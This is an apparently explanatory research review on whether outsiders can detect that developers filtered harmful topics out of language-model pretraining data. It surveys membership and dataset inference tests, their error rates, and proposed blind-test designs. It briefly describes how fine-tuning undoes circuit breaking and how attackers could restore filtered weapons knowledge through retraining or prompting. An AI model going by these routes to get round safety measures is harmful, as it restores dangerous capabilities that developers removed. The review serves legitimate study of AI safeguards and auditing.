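Outsiders can use a trace only if it survives later training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models further on Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions did not change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from 24,453 papers on the filtered subjects. This took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, according to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), the study co-lead's page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. The extra training amounted to about 0.06% of the tokens in the original run, so a developer who later added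 much more text on the subject could presumably close the gap. How slowly a model relearns a subject may also help to distinguish filtering from post-training.

The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each one with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when the abstract supplied the knowledge they lacked. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to use them, so a tester who lets a model search the web may find no gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

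Scores can also rise without the knowledge returning. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology texts that they had deliberately made false. They expected scores to fall further, but scores often rose. They suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A tester could mistake such a model for an unfiltered one.

Filters aimed at a tendency rather than at knowledge seem to leave a weaker trace. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. A few examples in the prompt could bring out the harmful behaviour, and the filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They propose that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without them. This fits a later result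 that O'Brien reports. When Tice and colleagues removed almost all discussion of AI from the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model, its misaligned behaviour in a simple test decreased only modestly. An outsider therefore has a better chance of detecting a filter for weapons knowledge than one for offensive language.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tested their token filter on medicine because their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted the filter to keep related subjects such as biology.

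Labelling tokens by hand would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. They found 600 features that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" could count as medical, not just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the full training set.

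The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. For the same decline in a model's prediction of medical text, token filtering also did less damage to its prediction of biology text. This is good for a developer but makes the filtering harder to infer, because a tester who looks for damage to neighbouring subjects will find less of it.

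The size of the trace also depends heavily on the filter's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A weak trace could therefore come from a small filter that works well or a large one that works badly.

Token filtering can also make a test of a single document misleading. Suppose a 1,000-token news article has 50 tokens about a disease, and loss masking is used so that the model is trained to predict only the other 950. A test that averages over the article would mostly reflect those 950 tokens and might correctly indicate that the article was in the training set, even though the model was never trained to predict the 50 tokens the tester cares about. The model may still have learned something from seeing those 50 tokens as context, which would not have been possible if they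 had been removed.

The gap is easier to see in what the models write. The filtered models could use medical words that appeared in a question, but nearly always used them wrongly. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating "bacteria". The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model did. So a model's use of a subject's vocabulary is weak evidence that the subject went unfiltered.

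Rathi and Radford also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. Classifiers using the filtered models' activations could tell medical text from other text almost as well as those using the unfiltered model's, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore recognise a subject as a whole but lack distinctions within it. A tester with the weights could look for this pattern.

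Filtering can change how a model responds to post-training. Rathi and Radford gave all their models the same training to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with token removal then refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Someone who could test only the finished assistants might wrongly attribute these differences to post-training.

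### Whether stronger models fill the gap

All of these models are small by current standards. If stronger models can work out what a filter removed, the trace a filter leaves will shrink as models improve. A reader raised this objection under O'Brien's announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, arguing that general text still contains "shadows" of the missing knowledge, such as physics, engineering principles and news stories that mention bombs, and that a clever enough model could assemble them. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove general science or the model's ability to reason. Another reader thought that a model so easily kept ignorant could not be very intelligent.

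In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering became much more effective as model size increased. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and they accept that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. They want experiments with models larger than 7 billion parameters.

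O'Brien has become more pessimistic about filtering. In 2025, he was encouraged that his team and Anthropic had reached similar conclusions, though he found them hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. In autumn 2026, he wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He also called the effect of Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro "pretty weak". His main worry is that attackers can train an open-weight model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. Neither attack requires the model to have inferred the material itself. A filter that fails as a safeguard for these reasons could still leave a trace that outsiders can detect.

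The dispute also combines two kinds of missing knowledge. A strong model may be able to derive how a process works from general chemistry, but it would need to have read which cell line a particular laboratory used. If so, the trace of filtering should last longest in arbitrary details such as names, numbers and dates. It should also last longer in a base model's next-word probabilities than in answers that a model can reason about at length. None of these experiments tested those predictions. A test would need paired models at several sizes, and questions sorted by whether general knowledge is enough to answer them.

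### A blind test

In every experiment described here, the researchers knew which model had the filter, information an outsider wouldn't have. No one appears to have published a blind test of inference methods on these models, but the materials for one exist. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, including versions saved before mid-training of the unfiltered model and of those trained with the strong, two-stage and weakest filters. They also published the filtering code and the unfiltered pretraining data, so someone organising a blind test could work out roughly which documents each filter removed.

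The organiser would hide the models' names, but a tester could still identify the models by downloading the public files and comparing probabilities. Testers should therefore submit their method as a finished program for the organiser to run. The program's input shouldn't indicate that the subject is biology. It could contain texts on twenty subjects, and the program would have to report whether the developer filtered any of them, which one, and roughly how much text was removed.

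The organiser could also ask which rule the developer used, using test texts that the strong filter removed but the two-stage filter kept. Such texts make up about 4.4% of the mid-training documents. The released set also contains unfiltered models that do badly on dangerous questions because of circuit breaking. A method that labelled these models as filtered would be detecting missing ability regardless of its cause.

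Each program should run twice, first without the unfiltered twin and then with it. In the first round it could use other public models for comparison, as an outsider would. The difference between the two rounds would show how much a method's success depends on the twin, which outsiders almost never have.

The released models are too few to show whether an inference method works. All 18 come from only four separate main runs, and a method that guessed at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking those four correctly by the amount of data removed. Only one of the four runs is unfiltered, which is far too few to estimate a false positive rate. To show with 95% confidence that a method wrongly flags fewer than 5% of unfiltered models, an organiser would need to test it on about sixty of them without a single false alarm.

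Each 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, so the extra models would have to be much smaller. That would restrict the methods the organiser could test. Rathi and Radford found that question-and-answer tests showed nothing for their models below 1.8 billion parameters, because even the unfiltered versions had too little medical knowledge. They had to compare how well those models predicted medical text instead.

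## Testing whether a single document was in the training data

To find out whether a filter removed a document, a tester could check whether the model trained on it. Researchers call this membership inference. Documents in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied it as a privacy threat. They queried classification models built with commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's, and found that they could tell from the answers whether a particular record was in the training data. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, for which membership alone is sensitive. Researchers still call such tests "attacks" because of this origin in privacy research.

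### How the tests score a document

The simplest test uses the model's loss on a document, which is the average negative log-probability per token (perplexity is the exponential of this loss). Training lowers the loss on the documents a model sees, so the tester picks a threshold and labels any document with a loss below it as a member of the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) credits this method to Yeom and colleagues. The method can mislabel documents because some text is easy to predict even if the model hasn't seen it. For example, an unseen page of stock legal phrases can have a lower loss than an unusual poem from the training data.

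Some tests try to correct for how predictable a document's text is. One divides the model's loss on the document by the document's size after zlib compression, since predictable text compresses well. Another subtracts the loss of a second model, the reference model, on the same document.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked at the least likely words instead. They reasoned that an unseen text tends to contain a few words the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the k% of tokens with the lowest ones:

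$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log p_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of those least likely tokens. A score closer to zero counts as evidence of membership. They found that k = 20 worked best. The invented example below instead uses a third of the tokens, two out of six, and treats each word as one token.

| Text | Log-probability of each word | Average of all six | Average of lowest two |
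|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry reached Oban before dawn | −0.5, −3.0, −1.0, −6.0, −1.0, −0.5 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Her uncle sold used farm tractors | −2.5, −2.5, −2.0, −2.0, −1.5, −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 |

The two sentences have the same loss, so a loss threshold can't separate them. With a Min-K% threshold of −3.5, the tester would label the first a non-member and the second a member, mainly because the first contains "Oban", the name of a port in Scotland. But the model may give "Oban" a low probability only because its training data included little about Scotland. Filtering makes this problem worse. If a filter removes most text about a subject, the subject's specialist terms become improbable in every document, and a tester using Min-K% may label even the documents that passed the filter as non-members.

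The likelihood-ratio attack, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* introduced, measures how hard each document is to predict. The tester collects a large pool of documents and trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of these models will have trained on any given document. The tester computes the document's loss under every reference model and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest. If $\ell$ is the document's loss under the model being tested, the score is

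$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}$$

Suppose a document's loss averages 2.90 in models that trained on it and 3.00 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 2.92, that result is about 3.3 times as likely if the model trained on the document as if it didn't, which is modest evidence of membership. Outsiders can rarely run this test because they would need data like the developer's, details of the developer's training process, and money for dozens of training runs.

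### Results on language models

Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests that need at most one reference model. They used open Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Every AUC was below 0.6 except on code from GitHub. For the largest model trained on the deduplicated Pile, the AUC across the whole corpus was 0.513 for the loss test, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference-model test.

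Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the tests' poor performance. The first is that a model trains on an enormous amount of text and sees most of it about once, so a single document has little effect on it. In support of this, the tests did better on models that had gone over their data several times. The second is that members and non-members share a lot of text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia non-members appeared somewhere in the training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUC of the loss test on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. But this selection favours texts unlike the training data, so the higher score partly reflects the model's general unfamiliarity with such texts.

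Because of such overlap, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target". Small edits also make membership unclear. When Duan and colleagues replaced one token in a member text with a random one, the tests nearly always labelled the altered text a non-member, although the model had trained on everything else in it. The tests could also mislabel a page if the developer had redacted a phone number from it before training and the tester scored the original.

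The poor results might have been the fault of weak tests. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models each time. Doubling that number barely helped. The models they attacked trained once on their share of C4, with more data for larger models:

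| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Across model sizes, the attack always did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Repeating the training data made a bigger difference than model size. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model that trained once on a full dataset, and 0.744 on one that trained twice on half of it.

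Verdicts on single documents were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, which change the order of the data. For many training documents, the attack's chance of recognising them was close to 50%, so it could give opposite verdicts on the same document for two models trained with identical filters but different seeds.

Of the 1,000 documents that the attack rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 for random picks. But Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to recite any of the 713 with meaningful probability, so a test that relied on recitation would have missed them all. The easiest of them to recite would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

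### Why early benchmarks overstated success

When Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced Min-K%, they reported an average AUC of 0.72, far higher than Duan and colleagues found. Their benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. The models could not have trained on the newer articles, but those articles also differed from the older ones in subject and vocabulary.

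Das and colleagues later showed how much this mattered by building a classifier that used only the words in each article and never queried a language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier recognised 94.7% of the members while mislabelling 5% of the non-members, far better than the best published attack on the benchmark. Duan and colleagues deliberately produced the same inflation by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards, which raised the AUC of the reference-model test on the largest Pythia model from 0.579 to 0.796.

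Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing a model saved partway through training. Because the training data is in random order, the text already used for training and the text not yet used come from the same mixture. Classifiers given only the text could not tell the two apart, and no attack did significantly better than chance on Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Tests for filtering face a version of the date problem that is harder to avoid. A filter removes documents because of their subject, wording or quality, so they differ from the ones it keeps. A test that appears to tell the two groups apart may only be detecting those differences, rather than whether the model was trained on the documents. A fairer comparison would use documents that barely passed the filter and documents that barely failed.

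*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) made nearly this comparison using OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2's developers had trained it on web pages that scored at least 0.01811 on a quality classifier. The researchers took 150 rejected pages from just below that threshold and 150 kept pages from just above it, and matched the two groups on vocabulary. The AUC was 0.56 across all the attacks included in the average, and 0.62 for the more effective ones. The kept pages should have been fairly easy to recognise, since each appeared about nine times in the training data. The samples were small, the filter targeted quality instead of harm, and the researchers tested assistants rather than base models, but this is still the closest published test of whether an outsider can detect a real filter's decisions one document at a time.

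On nine kinds of text from different training stages, the best of the 18 attacks tested averaged an AUC of only 0.68. Two attacks tied for that score, including the zlib test, one of the oldest. Without matching members to non-members, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. A badly matched comparison can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

### Tests that need only generated text

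Two methods from 2025 work on models that return no probabilities. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the model the opening of a document and sample many continuations. For each continuation, they measure how much of the document's real ending is made up of word sequences, or n-grams, that also occur in that continuation. They combine these scores, for example by taking the highest, and classify the document as training data if the result exceeds a threshold.

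On WikiMIA, this gave AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64 for three versions of GPT-3.5. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's date problem but use it because few benchmarks suit closed models. They found newer models such as GPT-4o harder to test and take this as a sign of better privacy protection. If they are right, a tester could mistake that protection for filtering.

*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has memorised a passage by hiding words that are hard to guess from context and asking the model to restore them. In one example, two people sit still "with our radar humming", and the hidden word is "radar". BERT, a small, older model, picks the words to hide. The paper counts a passage as memorised if the tested model restores at least two of the hidden words.

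They tried this on passages from famous books, which they presumed the models had memorised, and from books published in 2023, which could not have been in the training data. When they chose words by how many alternatives BERT rated as more likely, 82.6% of the passages flagged for GPT-4 came from the famous books, and the method flagged 63.9% of the famous-book passages. For Llama-2-70B, those figures were 64.4% and 7.0%. The two sets of books again come from different periods. Many websites also quote famous books, so a model has far more chances to memorise them than an ordinary web page. Because the method missed 93% of the famous-book passages for Llama-2-70B, its failure to recognise an obscure page is almost no evidence about whether a filter removed that page.

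### What a single exposure leaves behind

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared their model with a nearly identical one that had not seen the documents in question. No outsider has such a reference. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to choose which one of each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter version with the chosen documents included. The reference was the official model, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

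The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85.4% of these pairs, the inserted document's log-probability rose more than its partner's. The difference averaged only 0.022 per token and varied widely between documents. With a threshold that mislabelled 1% of non-members, comparing the two models identified 3.8% of members. A refined score that allowed for noise in each document identified 8.8%.

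Outsiders would do worse than the AUC of 0.767 reached with the near-identical reference model. Without any reference model, the best score had an AUC of 0.566. The public version of OLMo 2 from just before mid-training, which anyone could use as a reference, gave 0.603. A reference trained on the same data in a different order reached 0.745, but few developers release the data needed to train one.

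The trace also faded, and documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Repetition strengthened the trace. The test detected 6% of scientific papers from arXiv that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures come from small samples, but they suggest that testers will recognise pages a developer chose to repeat, such as the best-rated ones in Olmo 3's data, much more easily than pages that passed the filter and appeared once.

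About 89% of the average effect remained after the official post-training recipe turned the model into an assistant, though the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

A removed document can also appear to have been in the training data. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.042 per token, probably because most of the inserted text came from other arXiv papers. Insertion itself added only 0.023. If a filter removes one paper but keeps hundreds like it, a tester who compares the model with an older version could easily conclude that the removed paper was in the training data.

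### Why the false positive rate is unknown

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no membership test can prove that a commercial model trained on an ordinary text. An accuser would have to show that the test rarely gives the same result for models that did not train on the text. That requires knowing how such models behave, but the accuser has only one model, doesn't know its training data and can't afford to retrain it. The argument applies even when a developer collected the text and then filtered it out.

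Testers can estimate the false positive rate on other texts, but each substitute has a flaw. Texts published after the training cutoff differ in date from the training data. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but the developer may have last collected that source long before the cutoff, in which case the model trained on neither group.

Comparing a published text with its author's unpublished drafts can falsely indicate that the text was in the training data, because publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt from the books, the model would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have been trained on reviews,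 encyclopedia articles and fan pages that mention Harry Potter.

They allow three exceptions. The first is a random string that the author plants before publication, such as a nine-digit number on a news page. The tester ranks the real number against others the author could have chosen, by the probability the model gives each. If the model and its training data are independent of the choice of number, the chance that the real one ranks in the top $k$ of $N$ possible numbers is at most $k/N$. A test that flags the document when the real number ranks in the top 1% therefore has a false positive rate of at most 1%.

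Authors can also watermark a text by using software that slightly favours a secret, random set of words. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference, which a statistical test can detect. The remaining exception is getting a model to recite a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt.

These methods can show that a text reached the model, which would refute a claim that a filter had blocked it. They don't help to prove that a filter removed a text. If the model shows no preference for a planted number, a filter may have removed the page, but the crawler may also have missed it, or the number may have appeared once in the training data without the model learning it.

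### From single verdicts to the share removed

A claim that a filter removed a document can be wrong because the test labelled a document the model trained on as a non-member. Weak tests mislabel most members this way. The threshold that caught 3.8% of members for Banaei and colleagues missed the other 96.2%, so a "non-member" result would have been nearly as common for documents the model had trained on as for documents it had not. Even a correct result would not show why the document was missing.

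Such errors do not necessarily average out over many documents. Suppose 1,000 pages on a subject are all in Common Crawl, and the developer removed 600 of them and trained on the other 400. Suppose the test correctly labels 12% of members and wrongly labels 5% of non-members as members, which is roughly what to expect from an AUC slightly above 0.6. It would label about 48 of the kept pages and 30 of the removed ones as members, 78 in all. A tester who took these labels at face value would conclude that the developer removed 92% of the pages, when the true figure is 60%.

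If the tester knows both rates, a correction is possible. Let $f$ be the share of pages the test labels members, $s$ the share of members it recognises and $e$ its false positive rate. The share removed is then

$$r=\frac{s-f}{s-e}=\frac{0.12-0.078}{0.12-0.05}=0.60$$

But the denominator is small, so small errors in the other numbers become large ones in the answer. Chance alone could easily move the count of 78 to 61 or 95, which would put the estimate at about 84% or 36%. Wrong assumptions about the test do similar damage:

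| Assumed share of members recognised | Assumed false positive rate | Estimated share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% (both correct) | 60% |
| 12% | 3% | 47% |
| 12% | 7% | 84% |
| 10% | 5% | 44% |
| 20% | 5% | 81% |

Testing more pages, as dataset inference does, would reduce chance variation but would not correct a wrong estimate of the test's error rates. To measure those rates, the tester would need pages on the same subject whose membership is already known, because rates measured on other kinds of text may not apply. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source at a 1% false positive rate, they detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. A filter can also change the rates, because a model trained on less text about a subject will assign a lower probability to every document on it.

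## Testing whole collections of documents

A test that barely beats guessing on one document can still work on a large collection if its slight advantage holds for most of the documents. Dataset inference uses this to test whether a whole collection, such as an author's books or a newspaper's archive, was in the training data.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, set out the procedure for language models. Their example is a writer who suspects that a developer trained on their published books. The writer supplies the published text as the suspect set, along with a held-out set of similar text that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A neutral party with access to the model's loss then takes four steps:

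1. Split each set into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text. These include the loss, Min-K% and zlib scores, comparisons with small reference models, and the change in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms.
3. On part A, fit a linear regression that uses the scores to predict whether a text is suspect (0) or held-out (1). The regression learns how much weight each score deserves.
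4. On part B, use those weights to combine each text's scores into one number, then run a t-test on whether the suspect texts average closer to 0 than the held-out texts.

With 52 scores, the regression can find a combination that separates the part A texts by luck. That luck doesn't carry over to fresh texts, so the t-test uses part B. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer had not trained on the suspect set. Maini and colleagues count a p-value below 0.1 as a detection. They repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the results cautiously, so that the final p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten.

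The weights have to be learned separately for each collection because no single score worked on all of them. A score based on swapping in synonyms was useful on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on biomedical abstracts.

Maini and colleagues tried the method on 20 subsets of the Pile, whose creators had held out some text at random before anyone trained on it. Using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts, the test detected the training text of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model in every subset, often with p-values below $10^{-30}$. To check for false positives, they compared two halves of the held-out text, and no p-value fell below 0.1. But these checks used only 500 texts per half, so they were less likely to detect small accidental differences.

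The method requires the suspect and held-out sets to come from the same distribution, meaning that they differ only as two random samples of the same material would. It also requires that the held-out set has never been public, or the developer might have trained on it too. Unpublished drafts meet the second requirement but not necessarily the first, as Zhang and colleagues argued with their Harry Potter example.

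### How many documents a test needs

Suppose that the membership scores of trained-on and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width whose averages differ by $d$ standard deviations. As the tester adds texts, the random error in each group's average shrinks while $d$ stays the same. The number of texts needed in each group is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

Here 1.96 is the cutoff for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For $d = 0.05$, the formula gives $2 \times 56^2 = 6{,}272$, or about 6,300 documents per group.

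| Difference in standard deviations | AUC on single texts | Documents needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.514 | 6,272 |
| 0.10 | 0.528 | 1,568 |
| 0.20 | 0.556 | 392 |
| 0.50 | 0.638 | 63 |

The top row is close to the AUC of 0.513 that Duan and colleagues found for the loss test on the largest Pythia model. With 1,000 texts per group, a test this weak would detect the difference only about 20% of the time. Combining many scores can raise $d$, and doubling $d$ cuts the number of texts needed by three quarters.

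If a filter let half of its target documents through, the average difference would be half as large, and the tester would need about 25,000 documents per group instead of 6,300. The tester would also need more documents if the texts were related, because the formula assumes they are independent. Passages from the same book share a subject and a style, so 6,300 passages from fifty books give less information than 6,300 separate web pages.

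### When scaling up succeeds

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted the method to texts of different sizes, from single sentences to collections of 500 documents. These are the AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on three subsets of the Pile:

| Unit tested | arXiv papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
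| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

Small differences in paragraph AUC led to large differences in collection AUC. A paragraph AUC of 0.51 gave collection AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, while 0.53 gave between 0.6 and 0.9. Puerto and colleagues conclude that pooling is worthwhile only when the paragraph AUC exceeds about 0.51 and there is enough text to pool. The results also varied a lot between runs, especially on Hacker News. The researchers fitted the weights using 1,000 texts known to be in the training data and 1,000 known not to be, which an outsider usually couldn't obtain.

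Pooling failed on some subsets even with 500 documents: the AUC was 0.50 on GitHub code and 0.55 on both court opinions and Common Crawl pages. The Common Crawl result matters most here because most harm filters act on web pages. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) also had trouble with Common Crawl. They ran dataset inference on four Pythia models with up to 2,000 texts per set and got 28 of 32 answers right, but all four errors were failures to detect Common Crawl text that the models had trained on. They used only four membership scores, which may be why they missed text that Maini and colleagues had detected with 52.

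Text from later training is easier to detect. When Puerto and colleagues trained a smaller Pythia model for four more passes over some Wikipedia articles, the AUC for collections of 500 of those articles was 0.997. This suggests a filter applied only in mid-training might be easier to detect than one applied to the main run, particularly if the developer repeated the mid-training data.

These methods need the model's loss. For models that return only text, *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) proposes a form of dataset inference that briefly fine-tunes the model on a small sample. The researchers did this with GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface. Testers can use this method only if the company offers fine-tuning.

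### A test based on order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for benchmarks (collections of test questions) that controls the false positive rate without a held-out set. The order of the questions in a published file is often arbitrary. A model that trained on the file may still give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, which a model that did not train on it should have no tendency to do.

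In the simplest version, the tester computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. If $b$ of the shuffled versions score higher than the original, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If the published order was arbitrary and the model never saw it, the original is equally likely to take any rank. As with a planted number, the false positive rate is therefore at most 5% if the tester flags files with $p$ at or below 0.05. The difficulty of the questions and the familiarity of their subject don't matter, because every version contains the same questions.

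This version can't give a p-value below $1/(m+1)$, however many times the file appeared in the training data. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into about 50 blocks, compare each block's published order with the average of about 50 shuffles of that block, and pool the differences with a t-test. The guarantee then holds only approximately, but the test can produce much smaller p-values.

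They checked the test by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten benchmark files mixed in. The three files that appeared once gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test missed them all. Every file that appeared at least ten times gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$. Detection became fairly reliable at around four copies.

The guarantee fails if the order isn't arbitrary. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them. They recommend that benchmark publishers shuffle the questions before release and say that they did.

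If a developer claims to have removed a set of weapons questions, a clear preference by the model for their published order could refute the claim. A lack of preference would show little, because deduplication may have left only one copy in the training data. The test also doesn't work for ordinary web pages, because their paragraphs are in a meaningful order.

### From copyright to filtering

A tester in a copyright dispute tries to show that text was in the training data, but detecting a filter requires showing that text is missing. A high p-value doesn't show this, because the test may have been too weak to detect the text.

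The tester can avoid this problem by comparing two groups of public pages that a suspected filter would treat differently. For example, if the tester suspects that the filter removes pages with two or more terms from a certain list, they can sort pages from an old Common Crawl snapshot into those it would remove and those it would keep. If the developer used the filter, it trained only on pages from the second group, so that group's membership scores should look more like those of training data. If it didn't, and nothing else in the pipeline treated the groups differently, the scores shouldn't differ because of membership. A detected difference would now count as evidence for the filter.

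This comparison breaks the same-distribution condition by design, because the filter sorts pages by content, and content itself affects how well a model predicts a page. Splitting the texts into parts A and B doesn't help, because both parts contain the same difference in content. The regression may just learn which scores best distinguish the filtered subject from other subjects.

Adding more pages does not help either. In *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models*, Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that any fixed difference between the averages of two groups, whatever its cause, makes the p-value shrink exponentially as the groups grow. With 6,300 pages per group, a content difference of 0.05 standard deviations would cause a false alarm 80% of the time, as often as the test would detect a real membership effect of that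 size. When Ren and colleagues compared web pages from 2024 with BBC news from 2024, the p-value was very low, even though the model, Pythia-12B, was older than both sets.

Dataset inference can give a false positive even when documents are split at random. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them and trained a model on 450. They then used dataset inference to compare two groups of posts that the model hadn't trained on. The test wrongly identified one group as training data, with a p-value of 0.002 or less at every sample size. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the groups apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. Because each post had its own subject, taking several passages from each one turned chance differences between posts into differences between the groups.

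Zarzecki and colleagues found the same error with benchmarks. They tested OLMo 2 models of three sizes on MMLU and on DROP, a reading test, using each benchmark's test questions as the held-out set for its training questions. OLMo 2's developers had not trained on either set, but dataset inference flagged the training questions of both benchmarks for all three models. If a benchmark's training and test questions differ enough to cause this error, the pages a harm filter would remove and those it would keep almost certainly do too.

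### Designs that reduce the problem

Using only documents close to the filter's threshold makes the groups more alike. A page that scores 0.51 on a toxicity classifier probably resembles one that scores 0.49, but a filter with a threshold of 0.50 removes only the first. Statisticians use the same idea, called regression discontinuity, to study the effects of scholarships by comparing students who narrowly passed the qualifying exam with students who narrowly failed.

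Nobody appears to have tested a full version of this design on a harm filter, so what follows is a proposal. The tester would score a large sample of Common Crawl pages with a public classifier that the developer may have used, and compute a membership score for each page. Content should change gradually as the classifier score rises, and the membership score may change gradually too, but a filter should make the membership score drop suddenly at the filter's threshold. The tester should also look for drops at other points on the scale and in models known to be unfiltered. If drops of the same size appear there, the drop at the suspected threshold is weak evidence of a filter.

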